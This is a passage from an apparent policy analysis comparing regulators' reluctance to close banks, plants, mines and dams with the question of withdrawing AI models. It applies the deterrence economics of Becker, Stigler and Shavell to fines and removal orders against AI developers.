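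Officials thought the prepared plan might set off a panic, since the American failures had already shaken markets. FINMA (2023) says they considered the takeover faster and less risky. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). The plan also raised legal doubts, because turning the bonds into shares would have counted as a sale of securities under American law, and staff at the US securities regulator thought a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

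Others thought the danger was smaller. The Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large investors, who said the market had expected resolution and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. A Swiss expert group found that most of the foreign officials and private institutions it consulted thought the risk of a global crisis was considerably less serious than the Swiss authorities did. But they all spoke after the rescue had worked, and none of them would have been held responsible for a panic.

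The prepared plan also addressed only part of the problem. It would have left Credit Suisse with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators require. But the bank already met its capital requirements while customers were leaving, and extra capital might not have persuaded them to stay. Switzerland's Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) concluded that the country's rules were not designed for a crisis of confidence.

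The committee also found that officials had been lenient long before the crisis. In 2017 FINMA let Credit Suisse change how it valued its subsidiaries without immediately building up much more capital. Without that concession, the bank would have narrowly missed its capital requirements in 2021 and missed them by a wide margin in 2022. A regulator that wants to avoid a painful decision can make it less likely for a time by relaxing the standard that would trigger it.

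FINMA says it would have gone ahead with resolution if UBS had walked away. The parliamentary committee considers the outcome unclear, because officials were also keeping temporary public ownership and a forced merger in reserve. The resolution plan may still have been useful. UBS paid less than half of Credit Suisse's market value on the previous Friday, and Credit Suisse's board could hardly hold out for more when shareholders would otherwise have received nothing.

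A good plan for a bank's failure takes years to write, and Credit Suisse had one of the best. FINMA has since asked for plans with more options, including the orderly exit of a solvent bank from the market. FINMA's *Recovery and resolution* also reports that the emergency plan of PostFinance, another important Swiss bank, could not yet be carried out.

### The dispute over the written-off bonds

About 3,000 investors challenged FINMA's order to write off their Credit Suisse AT1 bonds, in roughly 360 cases. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) announced a ruling in the investors' favour in the first of these cases. The court held that the event required for a write-off under the bond contracts had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital and the state's help provided only cash. It also found parts of the government's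 emergency decree unconstitutional. The court cancelled FINMA's order but did not decide whether investors would get their bonds back.

FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended the other cases. Later rulings have mostly favoured the government. In July 2026 an American appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland, ruling that the country had acted as a regulator and not as a private party in the market (Corriere del Ticino, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione*, 2026). The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026).

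In October 2026 the Supreme Court also upheld the government's decision to cancel or cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top managers, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). The Supreme Court thought the lower court had read the law too narrowly in saying that the government could suspend the bonuses during the rescue but not cancel them permanently. The bond case was still undecided on 22 October, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) asked what the bonus ruling might mean for it.

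If the government loses the bond case, somebody could have to pay a great deal. The dispute also shows a risk of improvising. A resolution would have written off the same AT1 bonds under a law made for that purpose, but officials instead used a legal basis that they had added to an emergency decree the same day. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had a similar weakness.

### Estimates of the rescue subsidy

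Economists can use the price of bank debt to measure whether lenders believe in the reforms. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) found that the chance of a bailout implied by market prices fell significantly for the largest American banks after the 2008 crisis. After adjusting for changes in insolvency risk, these banks paid about 170% more than before for wholesale debt, which is money borrowed from professional investors.

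In the simple formula above, a 170% increase makes the premium for the same risk 2.7 times as high. For example, if lenders lowered their estimate of a hypothetical bank's chance of rescue from 70% to 19%, its premium would rise from 0.18% to about 0.49%, and it would lose nearly three-quarters of its original subsidy. The data run from 2001 to 2022. The Australian National University, where two of the economists work, summarises the result by saying that the chance that the government would not bail out an insolvent bank of this kind more than doubled.

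The Financial Stability Board (2021) had reached a similar conclusion in its own evaluation, finding that the reforms had made banks easier to resolve and produced net benefits for society. Investors seemed to find the reforms credible, though gaps remained. The board had promoted these reforms itself, so it was not a neutral judge. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, responded to a draft of the evaluation that "too-big-to-fail is still with us". He thought the board took too narrow a view of shareholders' capital. Besides preventing bankruptcy, ample capital keeps a bank from having to sell assets in a hurry after a loss, and such sales would hurt other banks.

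Their disagreement is partly about what to measure. Borrowing costs show what lenders expect a government to do, which may differ from what it does. Investors interviewed after Credit Suisse's rescue said they had expected holders of bail-in bonds to take losses, but those holders lost nothing. If the investors remember correctly, lenders believed the threat of losses more than they should have. Such belief can discourage risk for years, but it may not last once officials back down. The study by Berndt and colleagues covers American banks and ends just before the Credit Suisse rescue, so it cannot show whether lenders have changed their minds since.

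Higher borrowing costs also did not prevent the failures of 2023. Bondholders can charge a reckless bank more interest, but they do not manage it. The Swiss parliamentary committee blamed Credit Suisse's collapse on years of mismanagement by directors and executives who had defied repeated interventions by FINMA.

### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

Prosecutors face a similar choice when a criminal charge could destroy a company. In March 2002 the US Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, for destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients began leaving at once. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the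 jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had no business left.

Ten years later, the department was more cautious with HSBC. The bank admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. In December 2012 it agreed to pay $1.9 billion and accept an outside monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after five years if it complied with the agreement. Eric Holder, the attorney general, told senators a few months later that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, because charges could harm the economy. In 2016 Republican staff of a House committee reported that Holder had overruled prosecutors in his department who wanted to charge HSBC, and that British officials had warned about the effect on financial stability.

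The HSBC case is stronger evidence of leniency than anything in the record of orders against AI models. The bank had admitted the conduct, the law allowed prosecution, and the responsible official cited the economic danger as a reason for caution with large banks. Officials later made it possible to convict a large bank by making the conviction less destructive. In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade tax and paid about $2.6 billion, but regulators let it keep its licences, so the conviction did not close it.

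Arthur Andersen's clients coped better than its staff. They found new auditors within months, and often the same people did the work at another firm. The lasting harm was that only four large accounting firms remained, which made it harder to threaten any of them with the same fate. The rescue of Credit Suisse had a similar result. UBS is now Switzerland's only global bank, and the parliamentary committee notes that it is far larger relative to the Swiss economy than comparable banks are in other countries. If an order drove one of the few frontier AI developers out of business, it would be harder to threaten the remaining developers with another such order.

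### From banks to models

An AI regulator would have more time than a bank regulator. Rumours of closure can empty a bank in two days, but a model works as well as before while officials consider an order. Its customers may use the time to test alternatives. Even if the developer's lenders rushed to get their money back, that would not disable the model. So the fear of panic that led Swiss officials to set aside their plan is a much weaker reason to spare a model.

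Customers can also move to a competitor even if no one buys the failing business. Officials were willing to end Banco Popular and Credit Suisse as independent banks because a rival could serve their customers. The takeover of Credit Suisse is therefore less reassuring to a model's owner than it seems, since withdrawing a model and sending its users to a rival would be a similar outcome.

In one respect, though, banks are easier to replace than AI models, because a deposit is worth the same at any sound bank and models are not interchangeable. If thousands of firms had to switch models in the same week, many would need the same engineers and spare capacity. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were in a similar position, and officials broke their own rule to protect them.

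But officials did not extend that protection to the owners. They could separate the two groups because someone else can take over a bank's services. A court could treat a model trained on unlawful data similarly, by transferring the weights to a new owner or directing the revenue to a trustee. The developer would lose its asset, but customers would notice little. The Copyright Act's alternative to destruction, a "reasonable disposition", might allow this, though no court is known to have tried it with a model.

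A transfer would not help if the model itself were dangerous. Santander could run Banco Popular's branches safely because the branches themselves were harmless. A new owner of a model that helps people build weapons would acquire that ability along with everything customers wanted to keep. The regulator would have to take the model out of service.

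## Closures of plants, mines and dams

Training costs and public dependence tend to rise together, so if a regulator spares an expensive model, outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two protected it. The effects of cost and dependence are easier to separate at industrial sites. Some power plants cost billions and never served a customer, while some ageing steel mills were worth little to their owners but employed much of the local workforce. Officials should have found the unused power plants harder to close if money already spent protects a site, and the old mills harder to close if jobs and customers do.

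### American steel mills

The most systematic evidence comes from *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry* (Deily and Gray, 1989), which covers 49 American steel plants. In 1976, these plants made up nearly all the capacity of the companies that produce steel from iron ore. Between 1977 and 1986, regulators had to apply stricter air-quality standards to the plants while demand for their steel was falling, and by the end of 1987, 21 had closed. A regulator who insisted on expensive new equipment therefore risked closing a plant and putting thousands of people out of work.

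Deily and Gray counted the actions that federal and state agencies took against each plant every year, such as inspections, notices of violation and penalties. Cause and effect could run both ways, because regulators might go easy on a plant that was likely to close, and a company might close a plant because it expected strict enforcement. They dealt with this by first predicting each plant's chance of closing from its location, products, size and the age of its equipment. They then used the prediction to explain enforcement. In simplified form, the equation was

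log E = a·P + b·log J + c·log M + other factors,

where E is the number of actions against the plant in a year, P is its predicted probability of closing, J is its share of local jobs and M is the pollution it emitted.

Enforcement fell by 5% for each 10-percentage-point rise in a plant's probability of closing. It also fell by 2.2% when a plant's share of local jobs was 10% higher (for example, 11% instead of 10%), and rose by 2.1% when the plant emitted 10% more pollution. On these estimates, regulators would still act against a plant with a tenth of the county's jobs, but would take roughly 15% fewer actions than against an equally polluting plant with a twentieth.

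The cost to the company mattered much less. Deily and Gray estimated what each plant would have to spend to comply fully, and found no statistically significant effect of that amount on enforcement. The estimate covers future spending, so it doesn't quite test the effect of sunk cost, but the result suggests that regulators were responding more to the town's losses than to the owner's.

Some of the leniency may have had other causes. Regulators might see little point in making a company buy equipment for a plant that was about to shut. The effect of likely closure appeared only in counties with unemployment above 7.2%. Contrary to Deily and Gray's expectations, plants in high-unemployment counties faced more enforcement on average. They suspected that those areas were also more polluted. The result for local jobs is harder to explain by other causes.

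Regulators had good reason to worry about closures, because a 10% rise in expected enforcement increased a plant's chance of closing by 4.3 percentage points. Leniency also had a drawback, since Gray and Deily (1996) found in a later study of steel plants that stricter enforcement led to greater compliance.

Leniency like this would be very hard to detect in the record of orders against AI models. A regulator worried about a model's users could open fewer investigations or ask for less evidence, and so never have to decide against withdrawing the model.

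### The Taranto steelworks

The steelworks at Taranto in southern Italy, formerly Ilva, was once the largest in Europe. In July 2012 a judge ordered the seizure of its "hot area", where furnaces turn raw materials into iron and steel, after experts linked its emissions to deaths in the city. That December the government issued a decree letting strategically important plants keep producing while under seizure, and Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement in 2013.

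Later attempts to stop production also failed. Magistrates seized one blast furnace in 2015 after a stream of molten iron killed a worker, but ANSA's *Ex-ILVA furnace kept open* (2020) reports that a court let it keep operating. In 2021 a regional court ordered the plant's whole hot area to stop within 60 days. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, cancelled that order, according to SteelOrbis' *Court order to shut down Acciaierie d'Italia’s hot area overturned* (2021).

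The Council of State had already put the shutdown on hold during the appeal. According to FIRSTonline, it reasoned that a hurried shutdown would damage the plant so badly that production would end permanently. Even a temporary stop might have caused such damage, because a blast furnace can be ruined if it goes cold. An AI developer could use this argument against deletion, but hardly against a suspension, which leaves the weights intact.

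Local residents found a stronger legal basis in EU law. In June 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the plant's operations must stop if they posed "serious and significant threats" to health and the environment, according to ANSA's *Shut down Taranto steelworks if dangerous* (2024). It left a Milan court to decide whether they did. In July 2026 Milan's appeal court gave the company 90 days to shut the hot area. EUROMETAL's *Milan appeal court orders shutdown of ADI’s hot area* (2026) reports that production could resume only after the company removed all asbestos from the site and reduced dust to legal levels.

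Pace (2026) reports in *Ex Ilva, la Cassazione conferma lo stop all'area a caldo* that a government decree let the plant's administrators keep the furnaces warm while Italy's Supreme Court considered the case. On 29 October the judges upheld the closure and found it proportionate to the danger. The company's general manager told unions that nothing in the hot area was still running by 6 November, according to Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva, tutti gli impianti dell'area a caldo sono stati spenti* (2026).

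The plant still had about 8,000 direct employees, and Italy was less than a year from a general election. Reuters' *Italy’s top court upholds shutdown of former Ilva steelworks* (2026) cites Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's figure of around €5 billion committed to the steelmaker since 2022. That is more than €600,000 per direct employee.

Italy needed the Taranto steelworks less than it once had. Il Foglio's editorial *Ilva set to shut down following the Milan Court of Appeal’s ruling* (2026) reports that the plant was producing under 1 million tonnes of steel a year, although it had permission to make 6 million, and was losing €50 million a month. The company's northern mills relied on steel from Taranto, but the administrators planned to keep them running with imports. Il Post's *L'ex ILVA deve chiudere davvero* (2026) reports that the Genoa mill was promised 35,000 tonnes of steel coils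 a month from January.

The loss from closing Taranto was therefore smaller in 2026 than in 2012. Judges were also now making the decision, under an EU rule that an Italian government could not change by decree. Both changes probably contributed to the closure, but it is impossible to tell from one case which mattered more. Dependence on the plant had delayed its closure by 14 years, during which residents kept breathing its emissions.

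### A cement plant and its neighbours

In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), neighbours sued over a cement plant near Albany whose dirt, smoke and vibration damaged their property. New York courts had traditionally ordered a business to stop such a nuisance if the damage was substantial. But the company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there, while the trial court had put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000. The New York Court of Appeals issued an order against the plant but agreed to lift it once the company paid permanent damages.

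The judges considered giving the company 18 months to control the dust before the plant had to close. They doubted that one company could solve a problem shared by the whole cement industry in that time, and thought the neighbours could use the deadline to demand far more than they had lost. One judge dissented, arguing that the company would have no incentive to reduce its pollution once it had paid.

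The judges weighed the investment and the jobs together, so the ruling does not show how much each mattered. Considering the investment may have been reasonable, because a cement plant can run for decades and its recent construction cost is a rough guide to the value of its future output. Training cost is a much worse guide to the value of the future output of a model that its developer will replace in 18 months.

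The $185,000 also did not cover the harm to most of the people who breathed the dust. The judges declined to set air-pollution policy in a private dispute and considered only the harm to the neighbours who had sued. A judge in a copyright case against an AI developer may similarly hear very little about harm to anyone other than the rights holders.

### The Tellico Dam

Congress allowed the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to be completed after the U.S. Supreme Court had blocked it, even though hardly anyone depended on the dam yet. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that supplies electricity, had nearly finished the dam when biologists found that its reservoir would flood the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court ruled 6–3 that the Endangered Species Act barred the agency from completing it.

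The government had spent more than $100 million on the dam. The majority considered this irrelevant because, in its view, Congress had put endangered species first and left judges no room to weigh the fish against the dam. Justice Powell dissented because he could not believe that Congress had meant the law to stop a project so close to completion.

Congress then created a cabinet-level committee that could exempt projects from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economist and a member of the committee, pointed out that the dam was 95% complete but its benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it.

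In September 1979 Congress exempted the dam anyway, through a clause in a spending bill. Carter signed the bill, and the agency filled the reservoir that winter.

Tellico is the best evidence among these cases that sunk costs influence politicians. The dam's supporters could point out that it was nearly finished and would otherwise stand useless, and few voters would have followed Schultze's calculation. The supporters also wanted the jobs and lakeside development that the project promised, so the money already spent may not have been their only motive. Still, a regulator who correctly ignores a model's training cost could face legislators who take it into account.

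### Shoreham and Germany's reactors

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, near New York City, cost about $6 billion and never supplied electricity commercially. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal regulators required plans for evacuating the area around a reactor. In 1983, Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in one. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county.

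The owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, finished the plant in 1984 and ran it only for low-power tests. In 1989 it agreed with Cuomo to close the plant and sell it to the state for $1. Federal regulators granted a full operating licence that April, but the company never used it. The state let the company recover most of its investment through higher electricity bills.

Other power stations already supplied Long Island, so nobody there had to give up electricity when Shoreham closed. Closing the finished plant still meant losing the power it could have produced for decades. But people do not protest at losing a service they have never had, and many of Shoreham's neighbours were glad that it closed.

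Germany closed nuclear plants that had supplied about 22% of its electricity in 2010, the year Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended their permitted lives. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the same government took eight of the 17 reactors out of service, and parliament set closing dates for the other nine. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

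The long timetable reduced the loss. Germany had time to build wind and solar power, though it also kept burning coal, and critics still argue that it should have closed the coal plants first. Most of the reactors were old, so their owners had already recovered much of the construction cost and mainly lost future profits.

Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the closures in 2016. But it ruled that some owners deserved compensation for electricity they had been entitled to produce and for money they had spent relying on the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

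### Cobre Panamá

Panama closed the Cobre Panamá copper mine even though First Quantum, a Canadian company, had spent about $10 billion on it and it contributed about 5% of the country's economic output. The mine also produced 1% of the world's copper, according to Newsroom Panama's *Sources Say that the Panama Government will Recommend a Copper Mine Restart* (2026).

Panama's Supreme Court ruled the original mining contract unconstitutional in 2017, two years before production began, but the government let First Quantum finish the mine and start selling copper. It signed a new contract in October 2023, and protesters blocked roads across the country for weeks. In November the Supreme Court struck down this contract too, and the government ordered the mine to close.

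The government could safely ignore the 2017 ruling because few people were pressing it to act. By late 2023 the protests were stopping much of the economy, so keeping the mine open had become costly, as closing it would be. If enough people want a model withdrawn, an elected official may find it easier to withdraw it than to defend it, however much it contributes to the economy.

The closure had lasted three years by November 2026, but it may not be permanent. Jamasmie (2026) reports in *Panama panel backs path to Cobre Panama restart* that a ministerial panel advised the government in September to negotiate a restart, so that the mine's revenue could pay for an orderly closure later. According to Hernández (2026), in *Cobre Panamá volvería a producir*, any deal will have to respect the 2023 ruling and end First Quantum's arbitration claims against Panama.

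On 23 November the president's office announced the first official meeting with First Quantum since President José Raúl Mulino promised talks earlier that month. The government said no decision was imminent, but the company's shares rose 6% that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Panama government, First Quantum restart negotiations on Cobre Panama mine* (2026). Investors evidently saw a better chance of a restart.

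Panama has a reason to reopen its closed mine, because a disused mine needs years of expensive maintenance to stop it polluting the surrounding land and water. A government could keep a withdrawn model off the market indefinitely without a similar expense, because storing the weights costs almost nothing.

### Capital, dependence and the final decision

| Site | Capital at stake | People dependent | Substitutes | Who decided | Who received compensation | Did the decision hold? |
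|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taranto | Old, loss-making plant | About 8,000 direct employees in 2026 | Imported steel | Governments, then courts | Workers | Spared from 2012; closed in 2026 |
| Atlantic Cement | $45 million | Over 300 employees | Other cement plants | State court | Neighbours | Yes, the plant stayed open |
| Tellico Dam | Over $100 million | Almost nobody yet | Other power plants | Supreme Court, then Congress | Nobody for the halt | No, Congress reversed it in 15 months |
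| Shoreham | About $6 billion | No customers yet | Other power plants | State government and owner | Owner, through customers' bills | Yes |
| German reactors | 17 reactors, mostly old | Users of 22% of electricity in 2010 | Coal, wind, solar and imports | Parliament | Owners, from public funds | Yes, with a short delay |
| Cobre Panamá | About $10 billion | Thousands of workers; 5% of the economy | Copper from other countries, but few similar jobs | Supreme Court | Nobody so far | Closed since 2023; restart talks announced |

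The amount invested does not predict which sites survived. The two most expensive single sites closed, while Atlantic Cement, by far the cheapest site with a known cost, stayed open. Dependence fits the outcomes somewhat better, because it helps explain the long delay at Taranto and the ease of closing Shoreham. But it does not explain Tellico, and public opposition outweighed it in Germany and Panama.

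Six cases are too few to establish how often officials spare a site. They are also famous partly because they were unusual or bitterly contested, and the list leaves out plants that regulators never tried to close. The cases support only modest conclusions, such as that a site can be closed despite billions in sunk capital, and that dependence can delay a closure for many years without preventing it. The steel-mill study is better evidence about the usual effect of jobs because it covers nearly a whole industry, including little-known plants. But it measures routine enforcement, which is much milder than a closure order.

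The type of legal rule also seems to have affected the outcomes. The judges at Tellico and Taranto ordered a halt under laws that required one when a specified danger existed. In *Boomer*, the judges compared the two sides' losses, and the plant stayed open. The rules on removing AI models in the United States and the EU call for similar comparisons, so they leave more room for leniency than the Endangered Species Act did in 1978.

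A strict rule helps only if people who object to the result cannot quickly change it. Congress could exempt Tellico with another law, whereas the Italian government could not rewrite an EU directive. On this reasoning, a national government would find it harder to evade an EU rule on AI models than an American agency's policy, although EU legislators could still amend the rule.

### Compensation

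Closing a site is easier when the people who would lose from it expect compensation. Shoreham's owner agreed to give up a finished power plant because it could recover most of the cost from customers. At Taranto the government extended wage support for all the company's workers until June 2027 and also set aside money for contractors' employees, according to Il Post's *Tutti i dipendenti dell'ex ILVA saranno in cassa integrazione* (2026). Workers were already on strike when the government extended the support, and Sky TG24 reports that their unions still had doubts about the scheme in November. The money reduced the hardship of the closure but did not secure the workers' consent.

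Compensating the owner can defeat the purpose of a sanction. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer spent $500 million to comply with a rule because breaking it would lead to a withdrawal costing $4 billion. If the government reimbursed 90% of that loss, breaking the rule would cost the developer only $400 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

Germany had a stronger reason to pay, because the reactors' owners had done nothing unlawful and the government had changed its mind within months. A developer that followed every rule could make a similar case if a regulator withdrew its model because of a danger nobody had foreseen. Compensation might even improve safety in such cases, since a developer that expected it would have less reason to hide the danger. But the regulator would have to be confident that the developer had not known about the danger, which could be difficult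 when the developer holds most of the evidence.

Customers have usually done nothing wrong, even when the developer has. A regulator with the legal power could make the developer pay for customers' move to another model. This would not reduce the total cost of switching, but customers would have less reason to oppose the order, and the developer would still bear the full cost of breaking the rule.

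## What a doubtful threat deters

An order to remove a model can change what a developer does years before anyone issues it, but only as far as the developer expects it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave economists their standard way of analysing such expectations. People break the law, on this account, when they expect to gain more from the offence than from spending the same time and money on something else. For a developer that cares only about average outcomes, the cost to set against the gain is

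expected sanction = d × c × S,

where d is the chance that the regulator detects the violation, c is the chance that it then orders removal, and S is what removal would cost the developer.

In the hypothetical case used earlier, complying with a rule cost the developer $500 million and withdrawal cost it $4 billion. If d is 50% and c is 40%, the expected sanction is $800 million and the developer complies. If c drops to 20%, the expected sanction is $400 million, and breaking the rule becomes cheaper than complying even though the law and the penalty have not changed.

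Repeated violations are more likely to be detected. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the chance of at least one detection in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of detection for each offence. A developer that trains eight successive models on the same unlawful data, with a 10% chance of discovery each time, has a 57% chance of being discovered at least once.

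Becker also found that if offenders are neutral towards risk or dislike it, a government can save money by catching very few and punishing them harshly. This would suit an AI regulator with a small staff, which could threaten to delete models but seldom investigate. But it works only if the regulator can make the penalty harsher without making it less likely to be imposed.

### When a larger loss makes an order less likely

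Suppose that removing a model costs the developer and society the same amount, L billion dollars, that the regulator detects every violation, and that the chance of an order is e^(−L/5). This curve is illustrative and not based on data.

| Loss from removal (L) | Chance of an order | Developer's expected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | 82% | $0.8 billion |
| $5 billion | 37% | $1.8 billion |
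| $10 billion | 14% | $1.4 billion |
| $20 billion | 1.8% | $0.4 billion |
| $40 billion | 0.03% | $0.01 billion |

The expected loss is greatest for a model that would cost $5 billion to remove. Above that, it shrinks because the chance of an order falls faster than the loss grows. If complying costs $500 million, the threat deters developers whose models would cost between about $0.6 billion and $18 billion to remove. If the regulator detects only half of all violations, that range narrows to between $1.3 billion and $13 billion.

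A different curve can reverse the result. If the chance of an order were 1/(1 + L/5), where L is the loss in billions of dollars, it would still be 20% at a loss of $20 billion, and the expected loss would be $4 billion. The largest developers face a smaller expected loss only if doubling the loss more than halves the chance of an order. Officials have issued far too few orders against frontier models for anyone to estimate how quickly that chance falls as the loss grows.

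The developer's loss and society's loss can also differ widely. If customers can easily switch to a rival, removal might cost the developer $20 billion but society only $1 billion. On the exponential curve, the chance of an order would then be 82% and the developer's expected loss about $16 billion. A developer with strong competitors therefore faces a much larger expected loss than one of the same size whose customers have no alternative.

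A milder order can deter more than a harsher one. If permanently removing a model would cost $20 billion and suspending it $5 billion, then on the exponential curve the threat of suspension carries about five times the expected loss of the threat of removal, because the developer has more reason to believe it.

### Doubts about the evidence

Officials may also hold back because they are unsure that the developer did anything wrong. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that heavier penalties make conviction less likely when courts must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Setting the maximum penalty for every offence may therefore encourage crime, so Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the severity of the offence.

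Regulators can usually act on weaker proof than a criminal court requires, but they too have reason to want stronger proof when a mistake would cost more. Suppose that removing a model would prevent $10 billion of harm if a reported danger is real, and none if it isn't. If removal costs society $1 billion, it is worth ordering when the danger is more than 10% likely to be real, but if removal costs $8 billion, the likelihood has to be more than 80%. Evidence as disputed as Amazon's finding about Fable 5 could meet the 10% threshold much more easily than the 80% threshold.

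Better evidence can solve this problem, but it doesn't help when a regulator is certain of the violation and still thinks removal is too costly. Spending on model testing therefore makes the threat more credible in some cases. The developer of a widely used model has an incentive to create doubt, since a little more may be enough to prevent the model's removal.

### What a company has to lose

A company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company will treat it as a loss of $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and spend too little on making it safe.

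In Shavell's model, a company spends x on precautions, which reduce the chance of an accident, p(x). If the accident would cause harm h, society is best off when the company minimises

x + p(x)h.

A company that is neutral towards risk and has assets y, smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y instead.

Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and precautions costing $100 million would halve that chance. The precautions would save society $250 million on average but would save the start-up, which can lose at most $2 billion, only $10 million, so it will not pay for them. Anthropic held more than $110 billion in cash at the end of June (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), so it could pay for all $50 billion of damage and would have reason to take the precautions. The problem is worst for small developers and for catastrophes too large for even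 the richest company to pay for.

Insurance is only a partial answer. Shavell shows that companies with few assets have little reason to buy it, because much of the premium covers damage they would never have paid for. Insurers, in turn, can reward precautions only if they can observe them. According to Dina, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

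If the start-up in the example were liable for every accident, it would need assets of more than $20 billion before the precautions were worth buying. If taking the precautions freed it from liability, $10 billion would be enough. Penalties that spare developers who took specified precautions can therefore influence companies that are too small to be influenced by penalties for every accident.

Companies can also put their assets out of reach. When it became clear in 1990 that a new US law would in effect remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners began looking for ways to reduce their exposure. A developer could similarly release its riskiest models through a subsidiary that owns very little. Unlike a fine the subsidiary could not pay, a removal order would still stop its model from causing more harm, but the threat of removal would do little to deter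 the parent company.

### The same penalty for every violation

If every offence carries the same severe penalty, offenders have no reason to stop at a small one. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, Stigler writes, "he had just as well take $5,000".

The FTC usually orders deletion of models built "in whole or in part" from improperly obtained data. A developer that has already trained on one pirated library risks the same order if it adds another, so the wording of the order gives it no reason to stop. Copyright damages work better in this respect because they increase with every extra book. An agency or court may well be more willing to order deletion for the larger violation, which would give the developer some reason to stop.

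Stigler also observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then offers less protection. Deterrence depends on the difference between a developer's chance of receiving an order if it breaks the rule and its chance if it complies. Suppose those chances are 12% and 10%, and an order would cost $4 billion. The developer has good reason to worry, but complying reduces its expected loss by only $80 million.

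### Fines now on the books

A fine avoids much of the regulator's dilemma. Somebody else receives what the offender pays, so Becker puts a fine's net cost to society at about zero, apart from the expense of collecting it. Prison usually costs society more than it costs the prisoner. In the earlier hypothetical, withdrawal cost society a quarter of what it cost the developer when the model had few users, and twice what it cost the developer when the model had many. Withdrawing a very widely used model is therefore closer to prison than to a fine, and officials should be much more willing to impose a fine, though whether it deters depends on its size.

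Article 101 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to calculate its 3% ceiling on fines from turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic IPO招股书曝光 2025财年营收达45.9亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on a draft of its prospectus. A fine imposed in 2026 could therefore be at most about $138 million, or 18 hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate. From January 2027, the ceiling will be based on 2026 revenue. If Anthropic earns as much in the last quarter as in the third, the ceiling will rise to about $1.5 billion.

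The maximum fine is therefore lowest, relative to what a developer currently earns, when the developer is growing fastest. If compliance cost $500 million, a $138 million fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain. A $1.5 billion fine would be a deterrent if the developer thought the chance of being fined was above one in three. But the Commission can impose less than the maximum, and it has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

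Even an unlikely withdrawal can have a higher expected cost than fines of this size. Losing half its revenue for four months would leave Anthropic about $11 billion short. A 1.3% chance of that shortfall has the same expected cost as being certain to pay the maximum EU fine in 2026. In 2027 the chance would have to be about 14% to match the maximum fine.

In the EU, though, a developer can refuse an Article 93 request and pay the fine, so it may not consider the much larger loss from a withdrawal. The AI Office's newer power to order the withdrawal of finished AI systems is a greater threat.

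Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a withdrawal request, withholding documents and refusing access to a model for evaluation. A developer that expects an evaluation to reveal a violation carrying the maximum fine may therefore have little more to lose by refusing access, unless the Commission fines each offence separately.

American fines are far smaller. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A violation might still embarrass a company or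 help people who sue it, but the fine is too small to affect a decision about a frontier model.

### Certainty and severity

People with experience of criminal courts have long thought that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker quotes a British judge, Lord Shawness, who considered certainty of detection "far more important than severity of punishment". Two early studies that Becker cites compared rates of seven serious crimes across American states. Higher chances of conviction and more severe punishments both reduced crime, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

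Becker's explanation is that these offenders like risk. A 50% chance of losing $2 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion both cost $1 billion on average. Someone who likes risk will fear the 50% chance more, and someone who dislikes risk will fear the 1% chance more.

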